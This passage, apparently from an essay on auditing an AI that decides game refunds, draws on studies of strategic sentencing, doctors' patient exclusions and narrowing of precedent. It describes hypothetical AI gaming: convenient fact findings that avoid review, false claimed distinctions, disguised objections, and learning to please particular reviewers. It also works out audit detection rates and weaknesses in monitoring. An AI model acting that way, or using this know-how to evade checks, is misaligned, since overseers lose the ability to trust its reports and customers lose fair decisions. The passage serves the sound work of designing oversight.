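In the cases so far, the reviewer knows there is a decision to check. But a decision-maker may also have two routes to the same result, one of which attracts less scrutiny. Schanzenbach and Tiller (2005), in *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines*, studied this among federal trial judges, who could shorten a sentence by departing from the guideline range or by finding facts that lowered the range. For example, a judge could find that someone was a "minimal" participant in a crime, which reduces the offence level by 4, rather than a "minor" one, which reduces it by 2, and the difference between the two is vague. Appeals courts reviewed departures more strictly than such findings, which they overturn only for clear error.

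Schanzenbach and Tiller analysed 365,062 sentences from 1992 to 2001. The data didn't identify the judge, so they compared sentences in each district as the share of its judges appointed by Democratic presidents changed. The table gives their estimates, for violent, theft and drug crimes, of how much more lenient a bench of only Democratic appointees would be than one of only Republican appointees, depending on which party's appointees held the majority on the appeals court above. The second row leaves out departures that defendants received for helping prosecutors.

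| Form of leniency | Republican majority above | Democratic majority above |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in offence level from fact findings | 0.44 levels | 0.51 levels |
| Reduction in sentence from departures | 1.7 months | 8.2 months |

Democratic appointees made more lenient fact findings whoever reviewed them. They made larger departures only when the appeals court was likely to agree. When it was likely to disagree, the difference was 1.7 months, which can't be distinguished from zero. The frequency of departures did not change significantly. Judges don't seem to have replaced departures with fact findings when review was hostile, since they used the fact findings in either case.

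An auditor who accepted the judges' findings of fact would have missed most of this. Schanzenbach and Tiller found no significant difference between the parties' appointees when they compared defendants with the same final offence level. When they compared defendants who had the same level before the judge adjusted it, Democratic appointees gave sentences 7 to 9 months shorter for these crimes, for which the average sentence was 70 months.

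The shop's AI has a similar choice. It can claim that a removed mode justifies a refund after 2 hours of play, which triggers review, or it can count the playing time in the customer's favor and find that they played for less than 2 hours. The policy then guarantees the refund, so the AI doesn't need to claim a distinction. Anyone who audits the AI should check such findings against the original play log, not the AI's summary.

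The party of the president who appointed a judge is only a rough guide to that judge's views, and the study couldn't follow individual judges. Later work supports the main point that review constrains them. *Do Standards of Review Matter?* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2011) found that the gap between Democratic and Republican appointees grew significantly when appeals courts reviewed sentences more deferentially. But judges appointed before the guidelines departed from them more often than newer judges did, and stricter review didn't significantly narrow that difference. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review constrains judges less if they have little respect for the rules. An AI's habits from earlier training might similarly persist under a penalty that would deter a more responsive model.

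### Doctors who could exclude patients

In 2004, Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors according to the quality of their care. In the first year, these payments made up about a quarter of a typical senior doctor's pay, according to *Mind the gap!*, an analysis of the scheme. A typical practice could later earn up to 1,050 points at £124.60 each, or about £131,000 in total.

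*Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) describes a contract with 65 clinical targets. The doctors' score on each target was the number of patients who received the right care, divided by the number the practice declared suitable for it. Payment rose with this ratio between a lower and an upper threshold. Doctors could declare a patient unsuitable if, for example, the patient refused treatment or was already taking the highest dose they could tolerate.

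An exclusion closely resembles a claimed distinction, because the doctor accepts the target but says it doesn't fit this patient. It can also raise the score without any change in care. If a practice successfully treats 70 of its 100 patients with high blood pressure, it scores 70%. If it then excludes 10 of the other 30, it scores 70 out of 90, or 78%. The same would happen if a company scored its AI on how often it followed the guiding examples that applied, since each claimed distinction would remove a request from the count.

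The scheme required practices with unusually high or low exclusion rates to have their data verified, according to *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care*, which also reports a median exclusion rate below 6% after the first year. But *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* notes that doctors could exclude any number of patients, and that inspections were incomplete and of unknown effectiveness.

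Researchers disagree about how much gaming there was. Doran and colleagues (2008) found little among English doctors. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010), in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, concluded that differences in exclusion rates between and within practices suggested gaming, as did differences in how many patients practices reported with each disease.

These findings can both be true. Gravelle and colleagues studied different doctors, in Scotland, and a low overall exclusion rate doesn't rule out a few exclusions made for money. The payment formula helps reveal these because it stops rewarding improvement above the upper threshold. Honest exclusions should depend on the patient, not on whether one more would raise the doctor's income.

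A company could test its AI in the same way. An overall claim rate of 1% shows very little about gaming. But if the AI claimed distinctions in 2% of requests where a claim that survived review earned a reward, and in 1% of similar requests where it earned nothing, the company would have good reason to suspect gaming.

*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* brings together reviews which found that the patients doctors excluded were slightly more likely to be older, poorer or suffering from several illnesses, and more likely to die within a year. Doctors may have excluded these people because they were hard to treat, or may have rightly spared frail patients unsuitable treatment. A reviewer of an AI's distinctions would face the same uncertainty, because the requests that examples fit worst are also the ones where following the examples is hardest.

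### When narrowing an example is legitimate

Some departures that look like gaming may improve the rules. *Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below* (Re, 2016) describes how lower courts read Supreme Court rulings more narrowly than the most persuasive interpretation allows, for example on police searches and gun control. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, Re separates narrowing from distinguishing because a court that narrows a precedent declines to apply it even though its best reading covers the case.

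Re accepts that narrowing challenges the authority of higher courts and can make the law differ from place to place. But he argues that it also lets lower courts update obsolete precedents, limit the harm from the Supreme Court's mistakes and make their decisions more transparent. He wrote on SCOTUSblog that lower courts can sometimes tell when the Supreme Court has "written too broadly to account for legal nuances".

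In *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court*, Re argues that the Court may narrow a precedent only if it adopts a reasonable reading and doesn't contradict background legal principles. He explains in *Precedent's Unfulfilled Promise*, published in Judicature, that lower courts have less freedom because their duty to follow the Supreme Court is stronger than the Court's duty to follow its own precedents.

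The case for letting an AI narrow its examples is even weaker than the case for letting lower courts narrow precedents. Many judges narrow precedents, and others can compare the results before the Supreme Court decides, but a single model might narrow the same example in thousands of conversations at once. The people who write the guidance can also answer an AI much faster than the Supreme Court answers a lower court, so the AI has less need to act alone.

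Re's argument does show why the AI needs an honest way to object. Suppose it thinks the shop should never have denied refunds for excess play alone. If it can only follow the denial or claim a distinction, training may teach it to present its objection as a distinction, perhaps by citing the customer's politeness. It has less reason to do this if the log records objections separately from distinctions and they carry no penalty.

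### Users, reviewers and the company

A customer who invents a fact usually risks nothing, because if the lie fails, they only miss out on a refund that the policy never promised. With a penalty of zero, *g* / (*g* + *P*) equals 1, so the shop would have to catch every lie to make lying unprofitable. If the shop closed the accounts of customers who lied, and an account was worth $60 to its owner, it would need to catch only a third of the lies told to get a $30 refund. But it would also close some honest customers' accounts by mistake, and those customers would lose more than the refund.

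One successful lie can also change the outcome of many similar requests if the decision becomes a guiding example.

A reviewer who approves everything reduces detection to zero, and no audit rate can then deter the AI. The company may unintentionally encourage this if it measures reviewers by cases per hour and hears only from customers whose refunds the reviewers refused, because approval is then the fastest and safest choice. Test cases in the queue can expose such reviewers, but they should include sound claims as well as unfounded ones, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

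The company's own incentives can bias its reviews. A shop saves money when its AI wrongly denies refunds, so it may investigate refunds that were wrongly granted and ignore those that were wrongly denied. A developer that sells an AI by its approval ratings may be tempted to do the opposite. Either may also cut back on audits after a year with few problems, even though the audits may have helped prevent more.

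### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Helps against | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Reward honest reports separately from the task | An AI that knows its claim is weak | Sincere mistakes and customers' lies |
| Have the reviewer decide before seeing the claim | Persuasive wording | False facts in the request |
| Audit responses with no claimed distinction | Departures presented as ordinary applications | A company that ignores the results |
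| Verify the decisive facts | Customers' lies and the AI's convenient fact findings | True but irrelevant differences |
| Keep some reviewers out of training | An AI that has learned what its usual reviewers accept | Mistakes that all the reviewers share |

OpenAI's confessions method rewards honesty separately from the answer. If the shop reversed a refund and also penalised the AI for admitting doubt about it, the AI would be better off staying silent. But the AI can still earn the task reward for an unfounded claim, so a confession helps reviewers find such claims without deterring the AI from making them.

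Blind review limits anchoring and also reduces the reward for persuasive writing, provided that the reviewer's first decision counts. If reviewers routinely change their minds after reading the AI's claim, training will still favour persuasive writing.

Random audits are better at measuring an AI's undeclared departures from its examples than at deterring them. Suppose a shop audits 300 of its 20,000 monthly requests, or 1.5%, and its auditor recognises 80% of departures. The AI's chance of being caught is then 1.2%, so the penalty would have to be more than 82 times the gain to deter it. Software that flags every refund where the closest examples are denials would raise that chance considerably. The shop should also penalise an undeclared departure more heavily than a declared one that a reviewer rejects, because otherwise training may teach the AI to stop declaring departures.

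Verifying facts is the only remedy in the table that deals directly with customers' lies, and it also covers the kind of fact finding that gave sentencing judges their freedom. The reviewer only has to check the decisive facts, which are those without which the response would change. For the refund, that requires the update notes and the original play log. Facts that no one can verify, such as why the customer bought the game, should carry less weight when the stakes are high.

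A company can check for gaming by keeping some reviewers out of training, so that their verdicts never affect the AI's reward. If the reviewers used in training accept 90% of claims at first and 97% later, while the others still accept 90%, the AI has probably learned to satisfy particular reviewers instead of making better distinctions. The comparison works only if both groups see similar claims, and it gradually becomes less useful if the company keeps using the second group's verdicts to choose new model versions.

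A company can switch off all of these remedies, so outsiders must be able to see the results. *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines*, a study that matched identified judges with the offenders they sentenced, proposes open data and appeals panels with judges of different ideologies. The shop could publish its audit rates and the share of claims reviewers reversed, without customers' names, and let an outside auditor draw the samples. For a mixed panel, it could pair someone from finance with someone who handles complaints.
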